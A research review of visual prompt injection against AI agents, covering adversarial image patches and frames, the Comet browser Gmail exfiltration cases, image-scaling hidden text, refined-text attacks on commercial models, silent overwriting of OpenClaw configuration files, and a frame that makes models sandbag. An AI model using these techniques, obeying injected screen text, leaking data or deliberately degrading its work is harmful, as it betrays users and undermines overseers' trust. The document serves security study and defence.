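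Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, also found that an agent can produce an instruction without acting on it. They altered an area about 300 pixels square, such as an advertisement, in stored screenshots of real websites. Their main test agent, SeeAct, describes its next action in words and then matches that description to a button or link on the page. With a Llama model, the agent described the attacker's action in 95.0% of trials, but it both described the action and picked the right button or link in only 70.2%. With Microsoft's Phi-4, the two figures were nearly equal, at 98.3% and 97.2%.

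How far the rate falls depends on the attack as well as the model. When Dai and colleagues tested their reconstruction of an earlier method on Phi-4, the rate fell from 81.6% to 17.2%. They used stored screenshots, so even their second measure does not record an actual click.

### A shift of two pixels

The AgentHijack patches worked only in the position the researchers had trained them for. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues put a patch in its original position and in eight positions around it. The model produced the command in 11 of 12 trials at the original position and in none of the 96 trials elsewhere.

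Bissenali and colleagues ran more detailed placement tests on one of their picture frames, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It was a compliance frame, which makes the model help with harmful requests, rather than a persona frame. They had trained this frame to withstand blur, noise and compression, but not movement. They scored the model's replies to 313 harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful each would be to the person asking.

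| What happened to the framed picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Shown directly | 0.57 |
| Shrunk to 75% and enlarged again | 0.48 |
| Shrunk to 50% and enlarged again | 0.15 |
| Slightly cropped and enlarged, shrunk and pasted elsewhere, or shifted by up to two pixels | 0.09–0.15 |
| No attack | 0.07 |

The "shrunk and pasted elsewhere" test imitates a screenshot by shrinking the whole framed picture to 98%, 95% or 90% of its size and pasting it at a random position on a grey background. Even the mildest reduction removed most of the frame's effect. The model could still see the picture well, and its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed (69% compared with 70%).

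The shift test shows that the frame stops working because it no longer lines up with the model's grid of 28-pixel squares, not because the picture loses detail. Moving the picture leaves the pixel values unchanged, apart from a thin strip at the edge. But after a sideways shift of two pixels, each square holds two columns of pixels that used to be in the neighbouring square, so the model computes different vectors from the ones the frame was trained to produce. Shrinking and re-enlarging the picture blurs the frame but keeps it on the grid, which is why the frame survived the 75% test.

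An attacker who posts a framed picture online cannot control this alignment. The picture could start at any of 28 × 28 = 784 positions relative to the grid, and the browser or the agent's software might also resize it. Scrolling the page would move it again.

A real screenshot would probably be harder for the attacker than the grey background. The frame supplies almost a quarter of the image tokens when the picture is uploaded alone. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, it would supply less than 4%, and the rest would come from windows and text. Nobody has tested whether a frame can still steer the model when its share is that small.

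The evil and flattering frames for this model have the same width and sit on the same grid, so they would probably fail in the same way, but the researchers did not check. The weakness may not be permanent. Bissenali and colleagues call training through such shifts "a natural next step", since similar training had already made their frames resistant to blur, noise and compression.

### Images trained for more than one position

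Attacks on shopping agents suggest that this kind of training can work, at least for choosing an item on a page. In 2023, Bailey and colleagues needed a patch covering about half the image if it could appear anywhere. Two groups have since needed only a single product photo, by using the regular layout of shopping pages. The photo may appear in any slot of the grid, but the slots are all about the same size and the attacker can learn the layout in advance.

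Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, trained photos in different slots and beside different competing items. The agent refers to each item by a label that can change when the page layout changes, so the photo had to make the model choose the item's current label rather than give a fixed reply. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item.

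This happened in 91.9% of trials on average, across four agent set-ups running older open models. The best of three earlier attacks averaged 17.4% by the same standard. The 91.9% comes from tests that used new user requests but page arrangements already seen in training, so a completely new arrangement would be a harder test. Success was lower on home-service sites, where the photos were often smaller, at 69% to 80% depending on the model.

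Once the agent had picked the wrong item, it usually completed the transaction. With SeeAct, 90.0% of trials ended in the wrong choice and 86.9% in a completed purchase, booking or selection of a provider. Pop-ups, login requests and pages that failed to load caused most of the difference. The drop was far smaller than in AgentHijack, probably because the user had already asked the agent to choose something and the attack only changed which item it chose. Han and colleagues also excluded tasks that the agent could not complete without an attack, which removed some of the agent errors that made AgentHijack's attempts fail.

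Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, altered a product photo to draw a model's attention away from competing products, rather than to produce a particular output. Attention is the weight a model gives each token as it writes. They limited the change to 8/255, at the low end of what related attacks allow. They tested the photo on a mock shopping site with five products, where it could appear in any slot and the other products varied. The agents picked the attacker's product in 83.7% of trials on average, compared with 20%, the rate expected by chance, when the photo was unaltered.

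The effect also appeared in further-trained versions of the attacked models, so an attacker would not need access to an agent that a company had built on one of them. The wallpaper patches, however, failed on a close relative of a model used in training. An attack that draws attention to a picture may transfer more easily than one that must produce an exact program of several dozen tokens.

Redirecting an agent's choice looks much easier than getting it to carry out an extra command, although the experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison. In AgentHijack, EvoCUA completed the attacker's command in 6.7% of cases. In Seip and Hein's experiments, a version of EvoCUA picked the target product in 64% to 75% of trials, depending on how the agent wrote its replies.

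The product photo comes closer to persona injection than the other attacks, because it contains no command and the agent keeps working on the user's task. But it promotes only one item, and a persona would have to influence many different decisions. Unlike a command, a persona might also change only how the agent explains its actions. In the agents that Han and colleagues studied, the software keeps the action and discards the explanation, so an explanation written in pirate talk would have no effect on the computer. A trait could do harm in those agents only if it altered the action.

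## Why an agent cannot simply ignore what the screen tells it: the Comet browser

Patches computed from pixels work only on certain models, and many fail if moved slightly. Ordinary text has neither limitation, and in 2025 security researchers used it to hijack Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant sits in a sidebar, reads the page the user has open, and can click, type and visit other sites, including ones where the user is logged in.

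### What researchers found and what Perplexity fixed

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned in April 2025, about three months before the browser's launch. The security firm built five attacks. In each one, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the assistant followed instructions in the page's text and sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch.

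Sixteen days after the launch, Brave reported a similar flaw. Brave makes a rival browser and was building its own agent, so it had a commercial interest, but it published its demonstrations. Chaikin and Sahib describe the first in *Agentic Browser Security*. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion where one comment contained hidden instructions. The assistant looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply could take over the user's Perplexity account.

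That attack used the text of the page. In October, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* reported that a screenshot of the page worked too. Comet lets users take a screenshot and ask about it. Brave had put instructions in pale blue on yellow, which people can hardly see, on a page showing a picture of a yellow wall. Willison (2025), who reposted the demonstration, notes that the user had only asked who the author was. The assistant opened Gmail to look for a recent email.

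The table combines Brave's two timelines with dates from PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the page-text flaw |
| 27–28 July | Perplexity makes a first fix, and Brave finds it incomplete |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the flaw is gone |
| 20 August | Brave publishes the flaw, and later finds that Perplexity has not fully dealt with such attacks |
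| 1 October | Brave reports the screenshot flaw |
| 2 October | Perplexity makes Comet free for everyone |
| 21 October | Brave publishes the screenshot flaw |
| 22 October | Perplexity calls prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry" |

Perplexity's head of communications said of the August flaw, "This vulnerability is fixed." Brave's later tests contradict that, at least for attacks of the same kind. For the screenshot flaw, Brave's timeline lists no reply from Perplexity and no fix, and Willison was also unsure whether it had been fixed. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* (2025) describes BrowseSafe, a defence Perplexity built later.

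The screenshot report describes a single demonstration without a success rate, and the attack injected a command rather than a persona. The user also took the screenshot, whereas a computer-use agent takes its own at every step. Brave could not tell whether the model read the faint words directly from the image or a separate text-recognition program extracted them. Comet could have marked extracted text as untrusted before passing it to the model, but if the model read the image directly, there was no separate text to mark.

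### Text that appears when software shrinks a picture

Faint text is at least present in what the user sees, but Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures whose text becomes legible only after a product shrinks them. Many products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. Each pixel of the small copy combines several pixels of the original, with some weighted more heavily than others, so the small copy can contain a pattern that nobody would notice at full size. The firm used this to make pictures that looked harmless to the user but contained written instructions when they reached the model.

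Its main demonstration used Gemini CLI, a Google tool for giving tasks to the Gemini model from a terminal. The user uploaded a picture, and the model sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The tool offered no preview, so the user never saw the small version of the picture. The theft also depended on the default settings of Zapier, the service that connected Gemini to the calendar, which let the model take any action without asking the user. Requiring confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop it.

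The technique also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and several other products. One of them, Vertex AI Studio, displayed the full-size picture while the model received a shrunken version. Trail of Bits recommends that products avoid shrinking pictures or show users what the model will receive.

Trail of Bits tested uploaded files, not agents' screenshots. A screenshot would probably make the attack harder because, as with the picture frames, the attacker could not fully control the picture's size and position.

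Brave also tested Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The attack only required the user to ask Fellou to open the malicious page, because Fellou then sent the page's content to its model even without a request for a summary. A user watching the screen could have read the instructions, but attackers have less need to hide them because people use agents to avoid having to watch.

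### A screenshot has no labels

In a typed conversation, the software marks whether each part of the text comes from the developer, the user or the model. A screenshot usually arrives as a single image, which may contain the user's own documents, the browser's buttons, a site's form and a stranger's advertisement, and nothing in the input records which is which. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft list this missing record of origin among the basic design flaws of such agents. They mainly tested OpenAI's Operator. They also point out that instructions in a rendered screen get past filters that check only text.

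Labels on typed text offer limited protection because the model isn't forced to respect them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". An attacker can also forge the labels. In the Comet audit, the assistant often acted on page text that imitated a message from the user or the system.

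Older technologies also had trouble with mixing commands and data, and engineers solved some of it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as the caller's voice. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, so tones whistled into the phone no longer had any effect. A language model has no separate channel for commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the National Cyber Security Centre's view that the weakness may never go away completely and that organisations should concentrate on limiting the damage.

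### Why "ignore the screen" is not an option

Computers are usable largely because of instructions on the screen, such as the date format on a booking form, an installer's prompt to click Continue, or an error message identifying the field to correct. If a developer told an agent to ignore all of these, it could not finish many ordinary tasks. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) write in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that treating the screen as fully untrusted "destroys utility, while trusting it compromises safety".

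Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, roughly measured how much performance an agent loses when its planning model cannot see the screen. They tested CaMeL-CUA, an experimental agent built this way, on 400 web tasks. It completed 13% of them, compared with 55% for an ordinary agent. Part of the gap may come from other features of the design, such as writing a program for the whole task in advance. Newer designs that enforce separation outside the model lose much less performance.

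Choudhary and colleagues also give an example that shows where the difficulty lies, and it needs only a small change to cover personas. The owner of an online shop asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description. The page contains three pieces of text that matter:

- a form label, which says where the description goes and how long it may be
- the review, which a stranger wrote and which contains a request to paste it into the title field instead
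- a notice that asks AI assistants using the site to act as enthusiastic salespeople

The agent should follow the label, copy the review without obeying it, and ignore the notice. The table shows what it would do under each of four simple rules.

| Rule | Form label | Review | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every instruction on the screen | Follows it | Changes the wrong field | Adopts the role |
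| Follow none of them | May fill in the form wrongly | Copies it correctly, if it finds the field | Disregards it |
| Follow only what the site's operator wrote | Follows it | Copies it correctly | Depends on who the agent thinks wrote it |
| Follow only what serves the user's task | Follows it | Copies it correctly | Depends on whether the agent thinks the role would help |

The last two rules are sensible, but the agent may not be able to apply them from a screenshot alone. The notice could be part of the shop's software or an advertisement styled to match it. Even text in an official-looking place may come from a stranger, as when a seller chooses a product name. Seip and colleagues therefore count a region as untrusted if anyone other than the operator can change what it displays. This definition is clear, but a screenshot doesn't show who can change each region.

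The agent also couldn't decide whether to follow the text just by knowing who wrote it. The shop's operator has authority over what belongs in a form, but not obviously over how the owner's agent should behave. The agent has a reason to reject the review's request because it plainly conflicts with the owner's instruction, but the notice doesn't conflict with anything. An agent could adopt the role and still copy the review perfectly, so comparing its actions with the task would reveal nothing wrong.

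Text can also mislead an agent that has understood the task. Choudhary and colleagues distinguish deciding what to do from finding where to click. An agent might correctly decide to use the description field but click on the title field because of a misleading advertisement.

### Can a model learn which text has authority?

People can usually tell a form label from an advertisement by its position and wording alone, and a model trained on enough screens might learn to do the same.

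Agents were very bad at ignoring on-screen text in 2024. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-ups to two standard test environments and tried five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the agents clicked on a pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. The text attracted them, since they clicked on blank pop-ups in less than 4% of steps.

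The 86% comes from conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew the user's request and could refer to it in the pop-up. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the click rate fell from 93% to 54% for an agent that used only screenshots, and from 62% to 8% for a web-task agent that also received a list of the page's elements. Clicking on the pop-ups also did nothing, so they kept coming back. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) criticises earlier tests for using fixed pop-ups that an agent often couldn't dismiss, which can bias the results.

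Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. Adding that it should ignore instructions to click reduced the attack success rate for the screenshot agent from 93% to 52%, but Zhang, Yu and Yang warned that this wording might also make agents ignore useful instructions. In one of their examples, the agent wrote that it would click on the departure field of an airline's website, then clicked where the pop-up had directed it, so a monitor that read only the agent's reasoning would have missed the attack.

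Newer models are better at some of this. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), GPT-4o often clicked on misleading pop-ups, while GPT-5.1 largely resisted both pop-ups and banners. But GPT-5.1 consistently failed to notice when a shop redirected it to another domain or changed a price, and continued to the checkout. It may have learned to distrust things that look like pop-ups without becoming much better at judging what a page is doing.

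Attackers can also make a pop-up look like something the agent should follow. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups that looked like ordinary requests to sign in again or confirm that the visitor is human. The button led to a page or file that the attacker controlled, but the screenshot did not show the destination. An agent using only screenshots and running on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B did what the attacker wanted, such as typing into a fake sign-in page or requesting a malicious file, in 92% of runs. The main commercial agents use much larger models, so the rate may not apply to them.

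The same experiments give the best evidence on what context can and can't do. A detector called WARD cut the attack success rate from 83% to zero when the pop-ups openly stated a malicious task, but only from 92.0% to 91.5% for the ordinary-looking notices. When the researchers retrained it on those notices, it stopped all of them, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups with the screenshot agent and 77% with an agent that also received a list of the page's elements. The original detector had flagged about 1%.

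This was one small model, so a better detector might make fewer mistakes. But a genuine request to sign in and a fake one can look identical on the screen. If they differ only in where the button leads, more training on screenshots will not help a detector tell them apart before the agent clicks.

Models also have trouble when the answer is available. Seip and colleagues report that the open model Qwen3.8-27B, when labelling untrusted content under an earlier method, missed 44% of the free text that strangers could have written. The Comet assistant could evidently judge whether text had authority, but spelling mistakes could change its judgment. In one attack, it obeyed a fake system warning that happened to contain spelling mistakes, then recognised the warning as a fraud when the auditors corrected them.

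GPT-5.1 and the Comet assistant both separated trusted commands from untrusted data some of the time, so Schneier (2025), taken literally, overstates the problem when he writes in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* that language models have "no ability" to do this. Models can learn a useful tendency to distrust the right text, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to find only one page on which that tendency fails.

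Injected personas may be easier to defend against, at least when the instruction is in readable words. An agent needs information from the screen to know where to enter a date, but it rarely needs it to know what persona to adopt. A developer could therefore train the agent to take a persona only from the developer or the user, and lose little. There would be exceptions, such as when a user asks the agent to answer customers in the style set out in a document on the screen. The rule would also not stop a computed picture frame, which contains no instruction for the agent to recognise and refuse.

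## Do current models obey text in an image? The Repeat-After-Me study and the OpenClaw agent

Brave and Trail of Bits showed that text in an image could hijack a product, but a single demonstration doesn't measure how often this happens. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) measured it on three commercial models and three open ones. In many earlier tests, the user had asked for nothing in particular or was the attacker, so the text in the image didn't conflict with the user's request. In this study, the user made a genuine request for something else.

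### A hundred questions about documents

Each trial paired a picture of a document with an ordinary question about it, such as what is written in one field of a form. The attacker could only add a line of readable text to the picture, not change the question or the developer's instructions. The researchers used 100 questions in each of two scenarios.

In one scenario, the attacker wanted the model to make a tool call, a structured request that makes software do something, such as pay a bill. The developer had instructed the model to use the tool only if the user's request required it. A trial counted as a success only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right details, in the format that the software executes. Announcing the action or writing it as ordinary program code did not count.

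In the other scenario, the developer's instructions contained invented personal details, such as a health condition, and told the model not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if the reply contained the detail the attacker had chosen.

| Model | Tool call, plain written instruction | Tool call, refined text | Secret leaked, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
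| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 85% | 82% |

The plain instructions, which said in ordinary language what the attacker wanted, produced the tool call in at most 18% of cases on the commercial models and never extracted a secret from them. Perturbations computed on other models did worse. Two methods failed every time, and a third, from Ding and colleagues, reached 10% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% on the other two commercial models.

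For the refined attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote the text in the image after seeing how the target model had responded.

The 47% is the share of questions for which the search found a picture that worked within 1,600 attempts per question, not the chance that a model obeys any one picture it comes across. Successful searches typically took 17 rounds of 32 attempts on Opus 4.7 and one round on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who posts a picture on a website and waits for an agent to see it doesn't get these repeated attempts.

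The transfer tests are closer to that situation. Refined text still worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini when the researchers put it on a different document and asked a different question. Pictures refined against Opus 4.7 alone worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. Readable text can therefore transfer between different companies' models, while the computed signals mostly did not.

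The text was also usually visible. The success rate on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fell from 47% to zero as the text faded into the page, so a person could probably have read the text that worked on them. On Gemini, the rate was still 77% when the text had almost disappeared.

Chen and colleagues always attached the picture to the user's message. A computer-use agent usually receives a screenshot as the result of a tool call, and developers train models to give such results less authority than the user. The researchers expect their attack to work less well when the image arrives through a tool, but they did not test this.

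### Are words in a picture weaker than typed words?

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the plain instructions did so badly because models learn to follow instructions mainly from typed text, and so tend to treat words in a picture as data. The low success rates fit this idea but don't test it, because the researchers did not type the same instructions to the same models in these two scenarios. A model trained to resist injections might have ignored the instructions in any form.

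The difficulty of the goal also matters. On Qwen3-VL-32B, plain instructions in the picture got the model to leak the secret in 53% of cases but never to make the tool call. The model and the type of input were the same, so the difference can't be explained by the model treating image text as data. The success of the refined text doesn't refute the conjecture, since the researchers designed that text to depend less on whether the model accepts instructions from an image.

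*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison by giving ten models the same malicious content either as typed text or as a picture of that text. One of its tests used AgentDojo, a simulated environment of agent tasks such as banking and travel bookings. For five of the models, the table shows how often at least one of seven fixed attack wordings achieved the attacker's goal.

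| Model | Typed text | Picture of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Several models, then, are less likely to obey text in an image than typed text. Speech was also less effective. In a related test on GPT-Audio Mini, malicious content succeeded 1.3% of the time when read aloud, compared with 27.3% when typed.

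Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are different because they resisted the typed version too. Even with all the attacks found by people and automated searches pooled, turning the text into a picture only reduced the success rate from 14.3% to 11.9% on Opus 4.7 and from 19.0% to 16.7% on GPT-5.5, a difference of about one case for each model. General resistance to injection probably explains these two models' low rates in *Repeat-After-Me* better than anything specific to images.

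These pooled rates are also well below 47%. Chen and colleagues would expect this gap, because the pictures in AgentDojo arrived as tool results. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed and the automated searches in this study did not target Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap between typed and image attacks by comparing four open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. In Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of typed attacks from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of image attacks only from 0% to 4.8%. They conclude that the gap emerges with this training. InternVL3.5-38B doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it already followed 50.0% of typed attacks and 2.4% of image attacks before tuning, so most of its gap was already there.

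Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained three models to follow harmless instructions written in images, and attacks through images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, even though the training data contained no attacks. The researchers warn that training a model to operate a computer could have the same effect. If so, the models that read screens most would be the least protected against these attacks.

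### Reading a command without obeying it

Models' failure to read text in images doesn't account for most of the evidence on weak image attacks, though it would be a simpler explanation. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put commands into documents and had six models answer questions about them. The commands were to add a marker to the answer, put it in a certain format, or replace it with a fixed phrase.

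Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly identified the command to add a marker in 91% of pictures but obeyed it in 38%. GPT-5-nano identified it in 64% and never obeyed it. Gemini obeyed every time on the same pages when the user gave it permission to follow any instructions in the document.

The open model Qwen3-VL-8B gave a similar result. It obeyed about 1% of the marker and formatting commands when it saw the page as a picture, but 42% when it received a machine-made transcript of the same picture, mistakes included.

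Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, found the same gap between reading text and acting on it, using text that becomes readable only when software shrinks the picture. On average, four commercial models missed the text at full size but read it in a very small copy in 59% of cases. When web agents encountered such pictures, the attack changed their behaviour only about 4% of the time.

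Models might fail to follow commands in images because they reason too little to carry them out, rather than because they regard image text as lacking authority. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models are much less likely to reason step by step when they receive text as an image. Less reasoning could make a model fail at a complicated command, so this explanation fits the failed tool calls better than the failure to add a marker, which takes hardly any reasoning.

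The gap gives limited protection against an attacker who can try again. With one attempt, Qwen3-VL-8B added the marker 37 percentage points less often for pictures than for typed text, but with eight different wordings, the gap was only 3 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed the same pattern, while GPT-5-nano stayed much more resistant to pictures.

Liu and colleagues also found that an image command is harder to isolate inside the model. When they stopped the rest of Qwen3-VL-8B's input and its reply from drawing on the tokens that contained a typed command, the model never obeyed it. When they did the same to the image tokens covering a written command, the model still added the marker in 47% of cases, compared with 53% normally. The image encoder had already spread the command into the vectors for other parts of the page, so the model stopped obeying only when they blocked the whole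 page.

### Why VPI-Bench found higher rates

An earlier test, *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), produced much more alarming results. It used 306 test pages that imitated shopping, travel, news, messaging and email sites. Each page contained a visible instruction to do something the user had not requested, such as finding and uploading a private file. The table shows how often agents completed the attacker's task.

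| Agent | Amazon | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser agent | 100% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser agent | 96.5% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

Chen and colleagues modelled their plain written instructions on those in *VPI-Bench*, yet commercial models made tool calls in only 0% to 18% of cases. These models were newer than the ones tested in *VPI-Bench*, but several other things also differed between the studies.

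The browser agents in *VPI-Bench* could also read the injected text in the page's code, so their attack success rates don't measure obedience to text in an image. The computer-use agents relied on screenshots, which makes them the fairer comparison, and attacks on them succeeded much less often on the shopping and news pages. Access to the page's code doesn't fully explain the difference, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better as a browser agent on Messenger, the two kinds of agent faced different test cases, and Anthropic's computer-use software had its own protections.

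The attacker's task was often similar to what the user had asked the agent to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked for a summary. Sending a message is a normal part of answering email. Chen and colleagues' test instead used unrelated tasks, such as paying a bill when the user had asked a question about a scanned form.

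An agent in *VPI-Bench* could also work toward the goal over many steps, whereas *Repeat-After-Me* required an exactly correct tool call. *VPI-Bench* used a vote among three language models to decide whether the attack had succeeded. The votes agreed with human labels on completion 95% of the time, so lenient scoring probably explains little of the gap.

The email result is the most useful of these for someone deploying an agent. An agent's vulnerability depends on how naturally the injected request fits its current task, so a single rate for a model can't measure it.

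### Models released since

Results on newer models are uneven. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 never obeyed a command in a picture. It obeyed typed commands at most 5% of the time, so putting them in pictures could reduce its obedience only slightly.

Smaller open models remain easy to mislead when the text looks like part of a website. Zhang and colleagues used fake sign-in notices and security checks to fool an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B, then tried pages refined against that agent on two newer models. When the agents received only screenshots, the attacks succeeded in 92% of runs on Gemma 4 12B and 84% on Muse Glimmer 30B, averaged over ten defences. The agents may have complied because the pages seemed to present an obstacle to the user's task.

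Few independent image tests include the largest new models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could detect injections in the text of web pages, but it tested only four smaller models on screenshots. Developers publish their own injection rates, but without a matched test we can't tell whether the 47% rate for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would be higher or lower for their successors.

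### OpenClaw: from a picture to standing instructions

Chen and colleagues also attacked a simulated version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and can answer messages in chat services such as Discord. The attacker, a stranger in a Discord channel, could send the agent a message and a picture. The attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files, which OpenClaw loads as part of its standing instructions whenever it starts.

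OpenClaw's instructions warning the model not to obey outside content had some effect. Even after extensive refinement, messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fixed message with a refined picture succeeded in 90% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also made the change without writing anything in the channel that might alert its owner.

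The picture clearly added a lot, but the researchers report no results for a picture alone. They then sent one picture and one message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent rewrote the file TOOLS.md, and after a further message from the attacker it downloaded and ran a malicious script. This single successful run shows that the attack can work outside the simulation, but not how often.

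The planted sentences granted permissions, such as approval to contact certain websites, and none gave the agent a persona. But OpenClaw keeps its character in the same kind of file. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) lists four files that together hold the agent's persona, core values, owner profile and operating rules. The attack's targets included two of them, USER.md and AGENTS.md. The other two are IDENTITY.md and SOUL.md, and *ASTELD* (2026) describes SOUL.md as the file that defines the agent's personality.

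Such a file can set an agent's attitude to risk as well as its tone of voice. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) gave five OpenClaw agents different characters through SOUL.md. One was a bold adventurer who welcomed risky ideas and brushed warnings aside. An owner might enjoy that character in conversation, but it could also make the agent more willing to open a dangerous attachment.

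This is one way a single image could set an agent's character, though it would probably need an accompanying message. It would avoid several weaknesses of the picture frames. The image would have to work only once, and the persona would remain after the image left the conversation. Since the file is ordinary text, the persona might even survive a change of model. But the owner could also open the file and read it, which they couldn't do with a pattern of pixels. None of these studies used an image to write a persona into the file, so this route is plausible but untested.

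### A pirate would score zero

*Repeat-After-Me* deliberately did not measure personas. It counted an attack as successful only if it caused a materially harmful result, such as a leaked secret or an unauthorised tool call, and excluded "changes in response style". If an image had only made GPT-5.5 answer all 100 document questions in a different persona, the attack success rate would have been 0%.

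That choice makes sense for a security test, since a stolen password matters more than a change in speaking style. *VPI-Bench* similarly counted unauthorised actions and leaks of private information. But the definition also leaves out flattery, malice and political slant, which can do harm even if the model takes no forbidden action. A low score on these tests is therefore not evidence that a model resists persona injection.

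A persona might well be easier to plant than a tool call. Chen and colleagues note that it is fairly easy to push a model's output in some direction with an image, but hard to get an exact result. A persona is also less likely to conflict with the user's instructions, because a user who asks what a form says rarely specifies how the answer should sound.

The preliminary experiments in *Render Before Reading* give this some support. Six models nearly always followed a harmless instruction in an image when it was the only instruction they had. Some of these instructions, such as to answer in a particular language or in capital letters, were close to the thin personas of the self-interpreting images. But the user had typed nothing in this test, so a model could reasonably take the image as the user's request. When a typed instruction contradicted the one in the image, the models followed the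 typed one between 2 and 300 times as often.

The formatting commands that Liu and colleagues hid in documents are a closer match, since the user had asked a real question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite obeyed them in 60% of pictures, while Claude Haiku 5.5 obeyed them in none. But putting an answer on one line beside a marker is very different from adopting a character, and nobody has tested how current commercial models answer ordinary questions about a picture containing text that assigns them a persona.

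## Does a planted persona change what an agent does?

Leaving style out of security tests is a serious gap only if a hidden persona changes what an agent does, such as what it enters in a form, and not just how it talks. No one is known to have planted a persona through a screenshot and then measured the agent's actions. The best available evidence comes from tests of a picture frame that makes models do worse work, and from agents given a persona as text.

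### Worse work that looks normal

Bissenali and colleagues trained a frame to make a model sandbag, which means answering as usual but deliberately worse than it could. Sandbagging is a persona only in a loose sense, since it has no voice or character, but the researchers planted it the same way as the evil and sycophantic personas. It affects the quality of the model's work rather than its wording.

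They found the sandbagging direction by comparing the model's activations when it wrote valid programs that failed their tests with those when it solved the same problems correctly. They trained the frame only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then tried it on two specialised models that other developers had made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further.

| Specialised model | Test | Correct, untrained frame | Correct, sandbagging frame |
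|---|---|---|---|
| JanusCoderV-7B (coding) | MBPP | 57.0% | 21.8% |
| JanusCoderV-7B (coding) | HumanEval+ | 67.5% | 28.8% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B (mathematics) | GSM8K | 87.2% | 59.2% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B (mathematics) | MathVista, multiple choice | 80.5% | 59.7% |

Invalid answers rose by at most 0.6 percentage points, or about three answers in 500. The models still produced programs and numbers in the right form, but many more of these answers were wrong. The direction came from coding problems but also lowered the mathematics scores, so it seems to represent something broader than bad code. Three of the four tests contain no pictures, so the researchers put the frame around an unrelated photo. An attacker could therefore use a picture that has nothing to do with the task.

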